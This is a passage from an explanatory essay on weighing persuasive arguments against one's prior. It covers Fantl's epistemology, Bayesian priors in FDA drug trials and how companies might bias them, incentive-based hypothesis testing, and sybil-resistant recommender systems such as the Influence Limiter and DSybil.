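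This is a strong reason to prefer the experts' view in a field like ancient history, where most people's earlier opinion is based on almost nothing. But the listener must then judge who the experts are. Dutilh Novaes (2023) argues that arguments change minds less than philosophers like to think, partly because people choose whom to listen to by how reliable and trustworthy they seem. A manipulator who can't win on the argument can still try to look like an expert. Alexander cites medicine as a field that handles this well, because doctors ignore most exciting new studies and wait for institutions that specialise in sifting them. Doctors then have to judge a few institutions over many years, which is easier than judging thousands of papers.

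The two defaults can give opposite answers. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory sterilisation. A law student who commented on the essay at Slate Star Codex had found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for such laws. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, wrote no opinion, so we can't tell whether his Catholicism, his stubbornness or something else decided his vote. If he was falling back on a view he already held, it served him better than deferring to educated opinion would have.

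A person's own earlier view may also be the product of persuasion. Suppose a woman gave astrology a 5% chance of being true until a persuasive friend talked her up to 60%. She learns only afterwards how easily false arguments convince her. If she now resolves to stick with her prior, she will defend the 60% against everyone who tries to talk her out of it. If she had made the same resolution before hearing her friend's arguments, she would still be at 5%. Correct updating can't depend on the order of these events.

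The remedy is to apply the discount to old arguments as well as new ones. Her friend's argument multiplied her odds by 28.5. If it should have multiplied them by only 1.125, she should lower her probability to 5.6%. To do this she has to remember where she started and why she moved, and few people can do that for beliefs they absorbed while growing up. The same habit of discounting protects belief in astrology in circles where, as Alexander remarks, "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird.

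### Can a person know she is right without an answer?

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that a person may still know something after spending a good deal of time on an argument against it, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. For example, most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they still know that things move.

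He again reasons from likelihoods. Evidence against a belief is weak if the believer would expect to see it even if she were right. Someone with little training in statistics should expect a clever statistical case for psychic powers to look flawless to her, whether or not it is sound. An expert who can't find a flaw has more reason to worry, because she would probably have found one if it existed. So the amateur can sometimes keep her knowledge more easily than the expert.

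Fantl also distinguishes how convincing an argument looks from the fact that it exists. In his example, a surgeon has told a patient that he has a broken bone in his wrist. The patient then sees his X-ray in another doctor's office, with no visible break and a note saying so. He can't read X-rays, but he should still become less sure that the bone is broken, because it would be surprising for such an X-ray to exist if it were. But on a controversial question, everyone already knows that there are clever arguments on both sides, so meeting one is not surprising.

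A reviewer of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* agrees with many of Fantl's verdicts but thinks that expert agreement explains them better. The logician Graham Priest has argued that some contradictions are true. A non-logician who can't fault his argument may reasonably remain unmoved, but the reviewer says this is because she believes that most logicians are unmoved too. If she had no idea what logicians thought, her feeling that contradictions are obviously impossible would not be enough for her to know that Priest was wrong.

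The reviewer next argues that the amateur's ignorance also counts against her own belief. If she would find an argument against her view of the climate flawless even if it were unsound, the arguments for that view may have convinced her despite being unsound. Fantl replies that she may understand the evidence for her belief and lack only the skills needed to assess the counterargument, just as someone who witnessed an event might be unable to assess a statistical argument that it never happened. The reviewer answers that this is not enough unless she has reason to think the part she understands is representative of the rest.

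A novice and an expert who know the same thing may both meet an argument against it and find no flaw. The expert loses her knowledge, because she would have expected to find one. On Fantl's account the novice seems to keep his, even while he watches the expert change her mind, and the reviewer thinks this can't be right.

The likelihood ratio offers a solution. Suppose the expert fails to find a flaw in 10% of arguments for false claims and 90% of arguments for true ones. Her failure to find a flaw then multiplies the odds by 9, which would raise a credence of 5% to 32%. The novice's own failure multiplies the odds by only 1.125, but once he learns of hers he should use her ratio instead, and he ends up with nearly the same credence as she does. Fantl accepts something close to this, granting that a novice may lose his knowledge when he learns that an expert could find no flaw. But then the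 novice is protected only as long as he doesn't know how experts have reacted, and on most controversial questions he could find out.

Fantl also argues that if someone knows an argument is misleading, she shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology". In one example, a woman knows that George Washington was the first US president and hears that many historians are about to deny it on television. Fantl agrees that she would lose her knowledge by listening, so his principle seems to imply that she should change the channel. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion argues instead that people are obliged to update on available evidence unless something else they know undermines it.

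These positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because a convincing argument loses most of its force when it comes from an unreliable field. The woman can often estimate how much an argument should move her before she hears it, because she knows who is speaking and on what subject. In the table above, a panel of historians on American history belongs near the bottom and a pamphlet on Atlantis near the top, so she loses little by leaving the pamphlet unread.

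### The errors the rule protects

Alexander is glad that some people never acquire his habit. He says they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only people who can discover that something basic is wrong and spread the news until others take it seriously. If everyone dismissed every argument for a strange conclusion, any existing error would survive, including errors planted by earlier manipulators.

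Deference to experts therefore works only if the experts don't defer in the same way. Outsiders can defer to archaeologists about the Bronze Age because archaeologists read the arguments and sometimes change their minds. If archaeologists kept to the consensus only because it was the consensus, their agreement would add nothing to it, and a public that followed a thousand of them would be following whoever had persuaded the first few.

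Outsiders don't always have to be so cautious either. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) examines a similar rule, under which a reasoner drops any conclusion that a reliable critic doubts. He points out that this rule is the best policy only for a reasoner who can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, and that someone who can do so even imperfectly could do better without it. For the same reason, a listener who can sometimes spot a bad argument shouldn't ignore every argument.

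The listener will spot more false claims if she can check the steps of the argument. Suppose an argument for a false claim always contains a false step. If she catches that step only 20% of the time, false claims convince her 80% of the time. If the author sets out the steps plainly enough that she catches it 95% of the time, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises her 5% prior to 49%. Someone with a true but outlandish claim therefore has good reason to make the argument easy to check. A manipulator has reason to make it hard to check, so a listener can be suspicious of an argument that is harder to follow than its subject requires.

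As Fantl points out, a person who checks every step of an argument still can't learn from it which facts it leaves out. A book of pseudohistory may quote its sources accurately and still mislead by what it omits. An opponent who knows the subject has a motive to supply what is missing, and one experiment suggests how much that can help. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about a story they couldn't read. Two language models that had read it argued for different answers, and software checked whether their quotations from the story were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without one. If the two answers start out equally likely, 88% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7.

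## A drug company's prior before the regulator

A drug regulator is better placed than the reader of pseudohistory because it can check a company's claims against the results of a trial. But the company has a lot of money at stake and knows more about the drug than anyone else. If it proposes a Bayesian analysis of its trial, it usually proposes the prior too.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly avoided this problem by judging drug trials without a formal prior. In the usual analysis, a trial succeeds only if a drug that does nothing would produce such a good result less than 2.5% of the time. That calculation leaves out earlier studies, so it is a kind of default. Leaving them out is a serious drawback when patients are scarce. As Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains, children tend to be healthier than adults, so trials in children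 are hard to fill, and doctors give children many drugs that the agency has approved only for adults.

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using priors, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and took comments until 13 March. It was still a draft in October, when Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, described software that helps companies document their priors. Even the final version will not be binding. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, tells companies that the main message is that they must justify the prior and show in advance how the design would perform, not just that the FDA allows Bayesian methods.

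The FDA is mainly concerned with outside data that may not carry over to new patients, such as adult results applied to children. It says much less about companies choosing a prior to get a drug approved. The methods it recommends limit the harm in both cases, though their inventors designed them mostly for the first.

### From vague priors to sceptical ones

Earlier sections mostly used single probabilities as priors, but a trial's prior is usually a probability distribution over the possible sizes of the drug's effect. Suppose a trial of 100 patients measures the effect on a scale where 0 means no benefit and 0.5 is what the company hopes for. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is 0.2. Under the usual rule, the trial succeeds if the estimate is above 0.39.

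A noninformative prior uses no outside information, while a minimally informative one uses only general knowledge, such as how large a change in the outcome is plausible. The trial's data normally outweigh both. But the FDA warns that if the data contain little information about some quantity, a vague prior can give weight to values that everyone knows are unlikely and shift the estimate a good deal. Statisticians also don't agree on a single way to express ignorance.

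Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician who once taught a workshop on Bayesian methods at the FDA, thinks this could be abused. He told Undark that the field has no standard definition of a "weakly informative" prior, and that he has reviewed studies whose supposedly weak priors strongly favored one result.

A sceptical prior makes approval harder. The FDA suggests one might suit a drug whose close relatives have failed in several trials, or one unlikely to improve much on existing treatment, though it adds that such priors have not been standard practice. We can use the kind Spiegelhalter describes, centred on zero with a 5% chance that the effect exceeds 0.5. If the company must then show a 97.5% probability of some benefit, the estimate has to exceed 0.47 instead of 0.39. A useless drug passes 1% of the time instead of 2.5%, but a drug with the hoped-for effect passes 56%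 of the time instead of 71%.

### The evidence behind an informative prior

The FDA asks for much more justification before a company uses an informative prior. The company should explain why it can't run a trial without borrowing outside data, why those data are relevant, and how strongly they will affect the result. It should normally supply data on individual patients so reviewers can check whether the earlier patients resemble the new ones. In applications to use the drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin in children with type 2 diabetes, reviewers accepted supporting analyses that borrowed data from adults. The disease progresses differently in children, but reviewers judged its underlying biology similar enough to that in adults.

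The company should also fix its prior before the trial, so that it can't work backwards from the trial's result to a convenient prior. It should set its rules for including studies before it searches for them. The FDA adds that it can help to settle the method of borrowing before anyone has seen the results of the studies it would borrow from, but a company usually already knows the results of its own past trials.

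The obvious way for a company to cheat without lying is to choose which of those past trials to include in its prior. Suppose it has run five trials of a useless drug, each with a standard error of 0.2. The average of the five results will probably be close to zero, but the expected benefit in the best one is 0.23. A prior built on that trial alone would favor the drug, even though all its data would be genuine.

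The FDA therefore asks the company for a list of selection criteria drawn up in advance and an account of how it avoided preferring favourable studies. The company should also describe every source it excluded, explain why, and include evidence that casts doubt on the drug. This helps the agency to treat a missing study as the buyer in the disclosure example treated a silent seller, provided it knows that the study exists. The agency usually knows about American trials of unapproved drugs, because companies have to apply to it before running them.

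The agency's main example of borrowing from a drug's own earlier trial is REBYOTA, a product made from donated gut bacteria that prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. The main analysis of its final (phase 3) trial formally combined the results with those of an earlier phase 2 trial. Both trials compared the product with a placebo. The FDA accepted that the analysis supported the product's effectiveness and approved it in 2022. The earlier trial's relevance was easier to establish than usual because both trials tested the same product in a similar way.

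Even borrowing of this kind can start from an estimate that is too high, because companies usually run a phase 3 trial only if phase 2 went well. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.3, the phase 2 standard error is 0.2, and the company goes ahead only if the phase 2 estimate is above 0.3. Among such drugs that reach phase 3, the phase 2 estimates will average 0.46, even if nobody hides a trial.

The drug industry has mostly asked the FDA for wider use of Bayesian methods and fewer demands on trials that use them. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that PhRMA, the main trade group for American drugmakers, wants the FDA to say explicitly that Bayesian methods are not mainly for children and rare diseases. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization wants Bayesian trials to require no more paperwork than conventional ones.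 The American Academy of Pediatrics, by contrast, asked for finer distinctions, because adult data may suit a teenager but not a small child.

The two trade groups' members would submit the priors, so their dislike of the paperwork is not surprising. But one of PhRMA's objections is good. If the FDA asks for nearly as much documentation for a noninformative prior as for an informative one, companies have less reason to choose the noninformative one. PhRMA also asked the agency to define its categories of prior or point to literature that does, which would address part of Greenland's complaint. His other worry is that the FDA has often made exceptions to its own guidelines.

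### Fixed discounts

After choosing its data, the company must decide how much weight to give them. If an adult trial was large enough to prove the drug works in adults, a prior that used its results at face value would already satisfy the usual criteria for success in children. The children's trial could then do little to change the conclusion. The FDA says it will often be more reasonable to keep the prior centred near the adult result but make it less certain.

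A power prior does this by a fixed amount. The statistician raises the prior from the outside data to a power between 0 and 1, which sets how much each earlier patient counts relative to a new one. At 1 they count equally, and at 0 the earlier patients don't count. In one of Penn's examples the power comes out at 0.05, so twenty earlier patients count as one new one.

Reviewers can judge whether a prior is too strong by converting it into an effective sample size, the number of patients who would provide the same amount of information. In our example, 100 patients give a standard error of 0.2. A prior with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an effective sample size of 400, because halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. Raising the prior to the power of one quarter widens its standard deviation to 0.2 and reduces its effective sample size to 100. Different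 ways of calculating effective sample size don't always agree, so the FDA asks for it across the whole plausible range of outcomes.

Suppose the trial then gives an estimate of −0.1, meaning the patients did slightly worse on the drug. At full strength, the prior would turn this into an estimated benefit of 0.38. The quarter-power prior would still turn it into an estimated benefit of 0.20, because it gives equal weight to the trial and the company's number.

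A fixed discount also doesn't limit exaggeration. A company that wanted the 0.38 back could get it by centring its prior on 0.86, much as the sender in Brown and Nadendla's model exaggerated to offset the receiver's discount. The company would need outside data to support 0.86, and in practice the FDA has to prevent the exaggeration by demanding that evidence.

### Letting the trial set the discount

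A dynamic discount depends on how well the prior agrees with the trial data. The simplest version is a mixture prior, which has an informative component and a vague one. Each starts with a fixed weight, and Bayes' rule moves weight towards whichever component predicted the result better. The FDA says the weight on the informative component can represent the probability that the outside data apply.

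Let the informative component have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the vague one a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with half the weight on each. If *w* is the starting weight on the informative component, its weight after the trial is

$$w' = \frac{w f_1}{w f_1 + (1-w) f_0}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the probability densities that the informative and vague components gave to the trial's estimate. To get them, we add the trial's variance of 0.04 to each component's own variance. An estimate of 0.5 is about five times as probable under the informative component, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.84. An estimate of −0.1 is eight times as probable under the vague one, and the informative weight drops to 0.11.

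The final estimate is a weighted average of the two components' separate estimates. When the trial shows −0.1, the informative component gives 0.38 and the vague one gives −0.10, so the mixture gives about −0.04.

| Trial estimate | Weight on informative component | Final estimate, mixture | Final estimate, informative prior alone | Pull of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.01 | −0.28 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
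| −0.1 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The last column shows how far the mixture moves the estimate towards the company's number. The shift is largest, at about 0.16, when the trial estimate is around 0.15 to 0.2. It is small when the trial agrees with the company's prior, because the estimate is already close to the company's number, and when the two are far apart, because the mixture then gives that prior little weight.

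Unlike a power prior, the mixture resists large exaggerations, though a moderate one can still raise the estimate. Suppose the company knew that the trial would show 0.3. An honest prior centred on 0.3 would leave the estimate there. Centring the informative component on 0.65 would raise the estimate by half, to 0.46, which is about the most the company could achieve. Centring it on 1.0 would raise the estimate only to 0.31.

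Moderate exaggeration is also hard to detect. Statisticians speak of prior-data conflict when the trial's result would be surprising if the prior were right, and Penn's software measures it by the standardised distance

$$z = \frac{\text{trial estimate} - \text{prior mean}}{\sqrt{\text{prior variance} + \text{trial variance}}}$$

For the informative component and an estimate of 0.15, *z* is about −1.6. A gap at least that large would arise by chance 12% of the time, so a test with the usual 5% threshold finds no conflict, even though the prior's pull is near its maximum. The test would flag only estimates below 0.06 (or implausibly high ones). Penn notes that such tests usually have too little power to support a yes-or-no verdict on conflict. The software reports five measures, but all depend on the distance between prior and data relative to their spreads, so passing all five shows little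 more than passing one.

The maximum pull also depends on settings the company proposes. It would be about 0.31 if the informative component started with a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The FDA calls the choice of weight the main difficulty with mixture priors, and suggests that a formal survey of experts may help decide how much to borrow. In principle, the weight could also reflect how accurate the company's earlier priors had proved.

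The vague component is easier to overlook. If the company widens that component's standard deviation from 1 to 10, the change might look like extra caution, but the component then assigns very little probability to almost any realistic result. When the trial shows −0.1, the informative component therefore keeps a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.11, and the final estimate is 0.16 instead of −0.04. A reviewer who checked only the informative component would miss this change.

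Other dynamic methods let the company choose how fast borrowing falls as the gap between the prior and the trial data widens. The FDA says the most flexible of these, which it calls elastic priors, may be harder to justify for that reason.

### The dispute over false positives

The usual safeguard in an approval rule is a limit on how often a useless drug passes. The next table applies the same rule to each prior, counting a trial as a success if the probability of some benefit after the trial is at least 97.5%. The last column gives the trial's power, which is its chance of success when the drug's true effect is 0.5.

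| Prior | Estimate needed | Useless drugs that pass | Drugs with an effect of 0.5 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.47 | 1% | 56% |
| None (usual test) | 0.39 | 2.5% | 71% |
| Mixture | 0.27 | 9% | 88% |
| Quarter-power | 0.05 | 39% | 99% |
| Informative, no discount | −1.12 | nearly all | nearly all |

With the undiscounted prior, the company is almost certain of approval before the trial starts. The mixture is much safer, but it still lets through more than three times as many useless drugs as the usual test.

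If a regulator makes the rule strict enough that only 2.5% of useless drugs pass, the extra power is typically lost, as Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020. In our trial, a higher estimate always raises the probability of benefit, whatever the prior, so every prior leads to a rule that passes the drug if the estimate is above some cutoff. Only a cutoff of 0.39 passes exactly 2.5% of useless drugs. To reach that cutoff with the mixture prior, the regulator would have to demand a 99.5% probability of benefit instead of 97.5%. Power would then fall back to 71%, and the outside data would have no effect on the decision.

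The proof by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues covers any method of borrowing, including those that adapt to the data, as long as one test is the most powerful for every possible size of benefit. Many simple trials meet that condition. They say that a regulator who wants to use outside data has to replace strict control of false positives with some other standard, but they don't conclude that regulators should stop borrowing.

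Many Bayesians think the false-positive rate was the wrong standard anyway. It is the share of useless drugs that pass, whereas patients want to know what share of the drugs that pass are useless. The FDA partly agrees. It accepts strict control of the rate for some designs, such as complicated trials with noninformative priors, but advises against using it to measure how much a trial borrows. One reason is that it makes little sense to judge a prior that favors a benefit by assuming there is none. Another is that dynamic methods borrow less when the trial's result is close to zero. The mixture does this, but its false-positive rate still rises to 9%, as the table shows.

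Whether the Bayesian reply works depends on the quality of the prior. Suppose nine in ten drugs with this sort of record have an effect of 0.5 and the rest do nothing. If the regulator uses this mixture as its prior, only about 1% of the drugs that pass will be useless, and lowering that rate is not worth rejecting good drugs. If instead only one in ten works, and the company has selected its evidence well enough to hide this, 48% of the drugs that pass will be useless, compared with 24% under the usual test.

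Under strict control, the regulator doesn't have to trust the prior. Power drops from 88% to 71% here, but a company could restore it to 88% by running the trial without borrowing on about 155 patients instead of 100. A regulator with any doubts about the prior should probably ask for the extra patients if the disease is common, but there may not be enough patients with a rare childhood disease.

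As a partial compromise, the FDA separates the prior used to analyse the trial from the priors used to test the design. A company can propose an optimistic prior for the analysis, but should also simulate the trial under pessimistic assumptions, including that the drug does nothing. Reviewers can then see how often the design would lead them to approve a bad drug if the company were wrong, but they still have to decide how likely the company is to be wrong.

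### What the company's spending reveals

The biased adviser lost nothing by sending his message, so the receiver could learn little from it. But a company that pays for a large trial shows the regulator something about its real opinion of the drug, whatever prior it writes down.

How much a regulator can learn from a company's decision to test a drug depends on what the company stands to gain. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by testing it, so it won't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If companies tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. A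 stricter test that passed only 0.5% of useless drugs would make testing them unprofitable again.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, turn this into a way to use the company's prior without asking for it. Write *C* for the cost of the trial, *R* for the reward if the regulator approves the drug, and *τ* for the false-positive rate that the regulator allows. A company that isn't throwing money away runs the trial only if it thinks the chance of approval is at least *C/R*. The chance that the drug is both useless and approved is at most *τ*. So, by the company's own prior,

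$$P(\text{useless} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{P(\text{useless and approved})}{P(\text{approved})} \le \frac{\tau}{C/R} = \frac{\tau R}{C}$$

A regulator who wants at most a share *α* of approved drugs to be useless can therefore set *τ* to *αC/R*. Bates and colleagues suggest *C/4R*, which keeps the share below 25%. They choose a fairly loose target because rejecting an effective drug usually harms society more than approving a useless one. The threshold can't be much looser, because once *τ* exceeds *C/R*, companies can expect to profit from testing drugs they know are worthless. They would have plenty to test, since by one estimate they abandon 30,000 candidates for every one they take to phase 3.

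The next table uses their assumption that phase 3 trials cost $50 million in total and their two simplified versions of FDA practice. One version requires two successful trials, which a useless drug passes 0.0625% of the time. The other requires one trial with a stricter threshold of 0.5%.

| Reward if approved | Threshold for a 25% limit (*C/4R*) | Most approved drugs that could be useless, two trials | Most that could be useless, one strict trial |
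|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.25% | 1.25% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 0.125% | 12.5% | no limit |
| $100 billion | 0.0125% | no limit | no limit |

By this reckoning, the two-trial rule is 20 times stricter than it needs to be for a drug worth $1 billion, and five times too loose for one worth $100 billion. These figures are rough, because estimates of the cost of phase 3 trials run from a median of $20 million to an average of $291 million, and because the calculation assumes that a useless drug earns as much as an effective one once approved. In practice, insurers may refuse to pay for a useless drug and patients may sue, so Bates and colleagues think the real share of useless drugs is probably lower than their limits.

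The company's prior could be wrong, but Bates and colleagues prove a second version of the result that doesn't require companies to have priors. As long as the companies that run trials aren't losing money as a group, the same limit applies to the share of approved drugs that are useless. The drug industry hasn't gone broke, as it would have if it were badly overconfident about its drugs.

The regulator still learns only the minimum probability that the company assigns to its drug working. Suppose effective drugs pass the two-trial rule 80% of the time. A company that spends $50 million for a chance at $1 billion must believe its drug has at least a 6% chance of working. If the reward is $10 billion, the minimum falls to about 0.5%. The inference is therefore weakest for the most profitable drugs, where the company also has the most to gain from a misleading prior.

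In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates and colleagues go further and let the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. The regulator grants a licence that caps what the company can earn from the drug, and the cap rises as the trial's result becomes harder to explain by chance. The regulator sets the caps so that a useless drug would earn, on average, no more than the trial cost. A company that knows its drug is useless then can't expect to profit from testing it, and the regulator doesn't need a prior from anyone. But the caps depend on the cost of the trial, so a company that could overstate that cost would get a higher cap.

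## Recommender systems that limit each rater's influence

A regulator sees only a few priors from each drug company, so it can't learn much about which companies to believe. A film website may have hundreds of ratings from one user, and it can check whether other people enjoyed the films that user praised, so it can base the user's influence on how accurate their ratings have been.

Computer scientists have studied this problem for ratings rather than priors, but the two cases are very similar. Before a new rating arrives, the website already has a prediction, which serves as its default. The rating is a reason to change that prediction, but the rater may have an interest in the result.

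### False accounts

A recommender system predicts how much a user will like something, often from the ratings of people whose past ratings resemble hers. A seller can exploit this by opening many accounts, usually called "sybils" or "shills". Each account rates most products as an ordinary customer would, so that it resembles real users, and then rates the seller's own product highly. Yan and Van Roy (2009) note in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* that earlier experiments found this scheme effective.

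The seller may not need many fake accounts, because few honest people rate any one item. *DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, gives 1% or 0.1% of users as typical. At the lower figure, a seller on a site with a million users might have to outvote only a thousand people. He can also pay real users to vote. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, mentions a side market that sold votes on the news site Digg.

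Complete fallback, which here means ignoring every rating, would make the website perfectly secure but useless.

### How the Influence Limiter works

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a filter that sits on top of an existing recommender system. It makes predictions for one user, the target, and gives every other user a reputation based on how much they have helped to predict the target's tastes.

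Raters of an item arrive one at a time. Let *d* be the predicted chance that the target will like the item just before a particular rater speaks, and let *p* be what the underlying system would predict if it took his rating at face value. If his reputation is *R*, the new prediction is

$$\tilde p = (1-\beta)\,d + \beta\,p, \qquad \beta = \min(1, R)$$

With a reputation of zero he changes nothing, and with a reputation of 1 or more he has full influence. The target may later rate the item herself. Let *o* be 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't. The rater's reputation then becomes

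$$R_{\text{new}} = R + \beta\left[(d-o)^2 - (p-o)^2\right]$$

The bracket is the squared error of the prediction before he rated the item, minus the squared error of the prediction his rating implied. He gains if the implied prediction was closer to the truth and loses if it was further away.

Suppose the predicted chance that the target will like a film is 50%, and a rater with a reputation of 0.01 gives the film a rating that would normally raise this to 90%. The filter raises it to only 50.4%. If the target dislikes the film, the squared error is 0.004 higher than it would have been without the rating, and the rater's reputation falls by 0.0056 to 0.0044. If the target likes the film, the rater's reputation rises to 0.0124.

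An account's reputation can never drop below zero. Both squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket is at least −1 and the account loses at most *β*, which is no more than *R*. The account also loses at least as much reputation as the damage it does. This follows because squared error is convex, which means that a mixture of two predictions has an error no larger than the same mixture of their errors:

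$$(\tilde p-o)^2 - (d-o)^2 \;\le\; \beta\left[(p-o)^2 - (d-o)^2\right]$$

The left side is the damage and the right side is the reputation lost. An account's net damage across all the items it rates is at most its starting reputation minus its final reputation, so it can't exceed its starting reputation. If every account starts at *c/n*, an attacker with *n* accounts can do at most *c* total damage. Resnick and Sami call a system with this property (*n*, *c*)-robust.

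The designer has to choose *n* in advance, and the choice affects how much an attacker can change a prediction. If new accounts start at 0.01, an attacker who uses 100 of them on the film above can raise its prediction from 50% to 75%. If they start at 0.0001, the same 100 accounts raise it only to 50.4%, though an attacker with 10,000 accounts could still raise it to 75%.

The filter credits a rater only for changing the prediction. Once earlier raters have moved the prediction as far as the evidence justifies, an account that copies them earns no credit. Resnick and Sami add that a rater gains the most influence by rating honestly, so the filter gives honest raters no new reason to distort their ratings.

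### What honest raters lose

An honest newcomer starts with the same tiny reputation as a false account, so the website ignores most of the information in his early ratings. Suppose the prediction is always 50% before he rates, and each of his ratings justifies moving it to 82% or 18%. Using his rating fully would reduce the squared error by 0.1 on average, so his reputation grows by 10% per rating. Starting from 0.01, he needs about 48 ratings to reach full influence, because $1.1^{48}$ is about 97. Starting from 0.0001, he needs about 97 ratings.

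The last column of the table shows the total accuracy the website loses along the way, measured in full-value ratings.

| Starting reputation | Accounts needed for one unit of damage | Ratings until full influence | Ratings' worth of information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 24 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 48 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 97 | 81 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 145 | 130 |

To protect against a hundred times as many accounts, the honest rater must give about 48 more ratings, whatever the starting point. Reputation grows by multiplication, so the time it takes to grow depends on the logarithm of its starting value.

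(The steady 10% is a simplification. This rater gains 22% when his rating points the right way and loses 42% when it doesn't. That averages to 10%, but a few losses undo many gains, and a typical run of ratings grows by only about 6% each time. He would more often need about 76 ratings from 0.01, and 151 from 0.0001.)

Resnick and Sami measure the information in a rating by how much it would reduce the prediction's expected error if the system used it fully. They proved that the total information the Influence Limiter discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n/c*), however many items he rates. An honest rater who keeps rating long enough therefore loses only a small share of his information.

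It is natural to hope that a cleverer design could avoid even this loss. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that none can. Any system that is robust against *n* false accounts must, in the worst case, discard about log *n* of information from each genuine rater. (The exact quantity is again proportional to log(*n/c*), so allowing ten times as much damage saves as much information as facing ten times fewer accounts.)

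In the proof, an attacker's accounts rate at random. Take a simple case in which the target likes half of all films and an expert always knows which. Each of the expert's ratings then carries one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The attacker has 10,000 accounts that flip coins. About 5,000 of them will be right about the first film, 2,500 about the first two and ten about the first ten. The expected number with a perfect record first falls below one at the fourteenth film. Until then, giving full influence to everyone with a perfect record would also give it to some of the guessers, whose next ratings will be worthless. The website therefore has to forgo about 13 bits of the expert's information, which is close to the base-2 logarithm of the number of attacking accounts (13.3).

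A less reliable rater needs a longer record because each rating carries less information. A rater who is right 82% of the time provides about 0.31 bits per rating, so he needs about 43 ratings to provide 13.3 bits. The table gives 97 for the same rater and number of accounts. Resnick and Sami acknowledge a gap of this kind between their upper and lower bounds, which grow at the same rate but differ by a constant factor.

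If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, *n* is infinite, and a robust system has to discard everything honest raters say. This is one of the few cases in which falling back completely to the default is the only safe policy. Whether a website has to do this depends on how many false accounts an attacker can create.

### Tests on real ratings

The Influence Limiter learns about each rater separately. A website can also look at all its data together and let the target's own ratings show which parts of it to trust. Yan and Van Roy study systems whose predictions are a weighted average of what they would have learned from the honest ratings alone and from the false ones alone. Each time the target rates something, weight moves towards whichever part predicted her rating better, as in the mixture priors that drug companies use. They prove that

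$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

where *r* is the share of the data that manipulators supplied and *n* is now the number of items the target has rated. Distortion is the average gap between the predictions with and without the false data, measured by a standard quantity called Kullback-Leibler divergence.

In their example, a system predicts correctly 80% of the time without manipulation, and manipulators supply 10% of the ratings. The system can keep its accuracy at 75% or more by waiting until a new user has rated 21 items before recommending anything to her. By the same formula, it would need 139 ratings from her if manipulators supplied half the data, and about 920 if they supplied 99%. The burden of protection is again logarithmic, but here it falls on the user receiving recommendations rather than on the people whose ratings inform them.

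Yan and Van Roy also added false ratings to a public set of Netflix film ratings. The bound doesn't cover the common nearest-neighbour method, which relies on the few users most similar to the target, and the false ratings distorted that method far more than the bound allows. Distortion stayed below the bound for two methods of the kind they recommend. All three methods were reasonably accurate. However, the bound applies to the average distortion over many items, so a seller could still manipulate the results for a single product.

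Yu and colleagues designed DSybil for sites such as Digg, where each item is either good or bad and a user wants to find some of the good ones, not all of them. They noticed that a few very active users vote for most of the good items. When a user likes an item, DSybil gives more trust to the people who had already voted for it, but only if the voters she already trusted weren't providing enough help. This rule denies trust to some honest voters, but it also gives false accounts fewer chances to earn it.

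Under the worst attack, the number of bad recommendations DSybil makes grows with the logarithm of the number of false accounts that vote on an item. Yu and colleagues prove that this growth rate is the best possible. They tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg, with an average of 1,239 honest voters per item. Even with 10 billion false voters per item, only about 12% of recommendations were bad. The figure fell to about 6% if the user had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% after a month. Most of the benefit of a trusted record therefore came from the first day, at least for someone who reads many stories a day.

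DSybil still needs some limit on false votes. Its designers suggest that when an item attracts a suspicious number of votes, each voting account should have to solve a weekly puzzle that takes a computer one minute. Ten billion votes would then require about a million computers.

### Strangers who rarely meet twice

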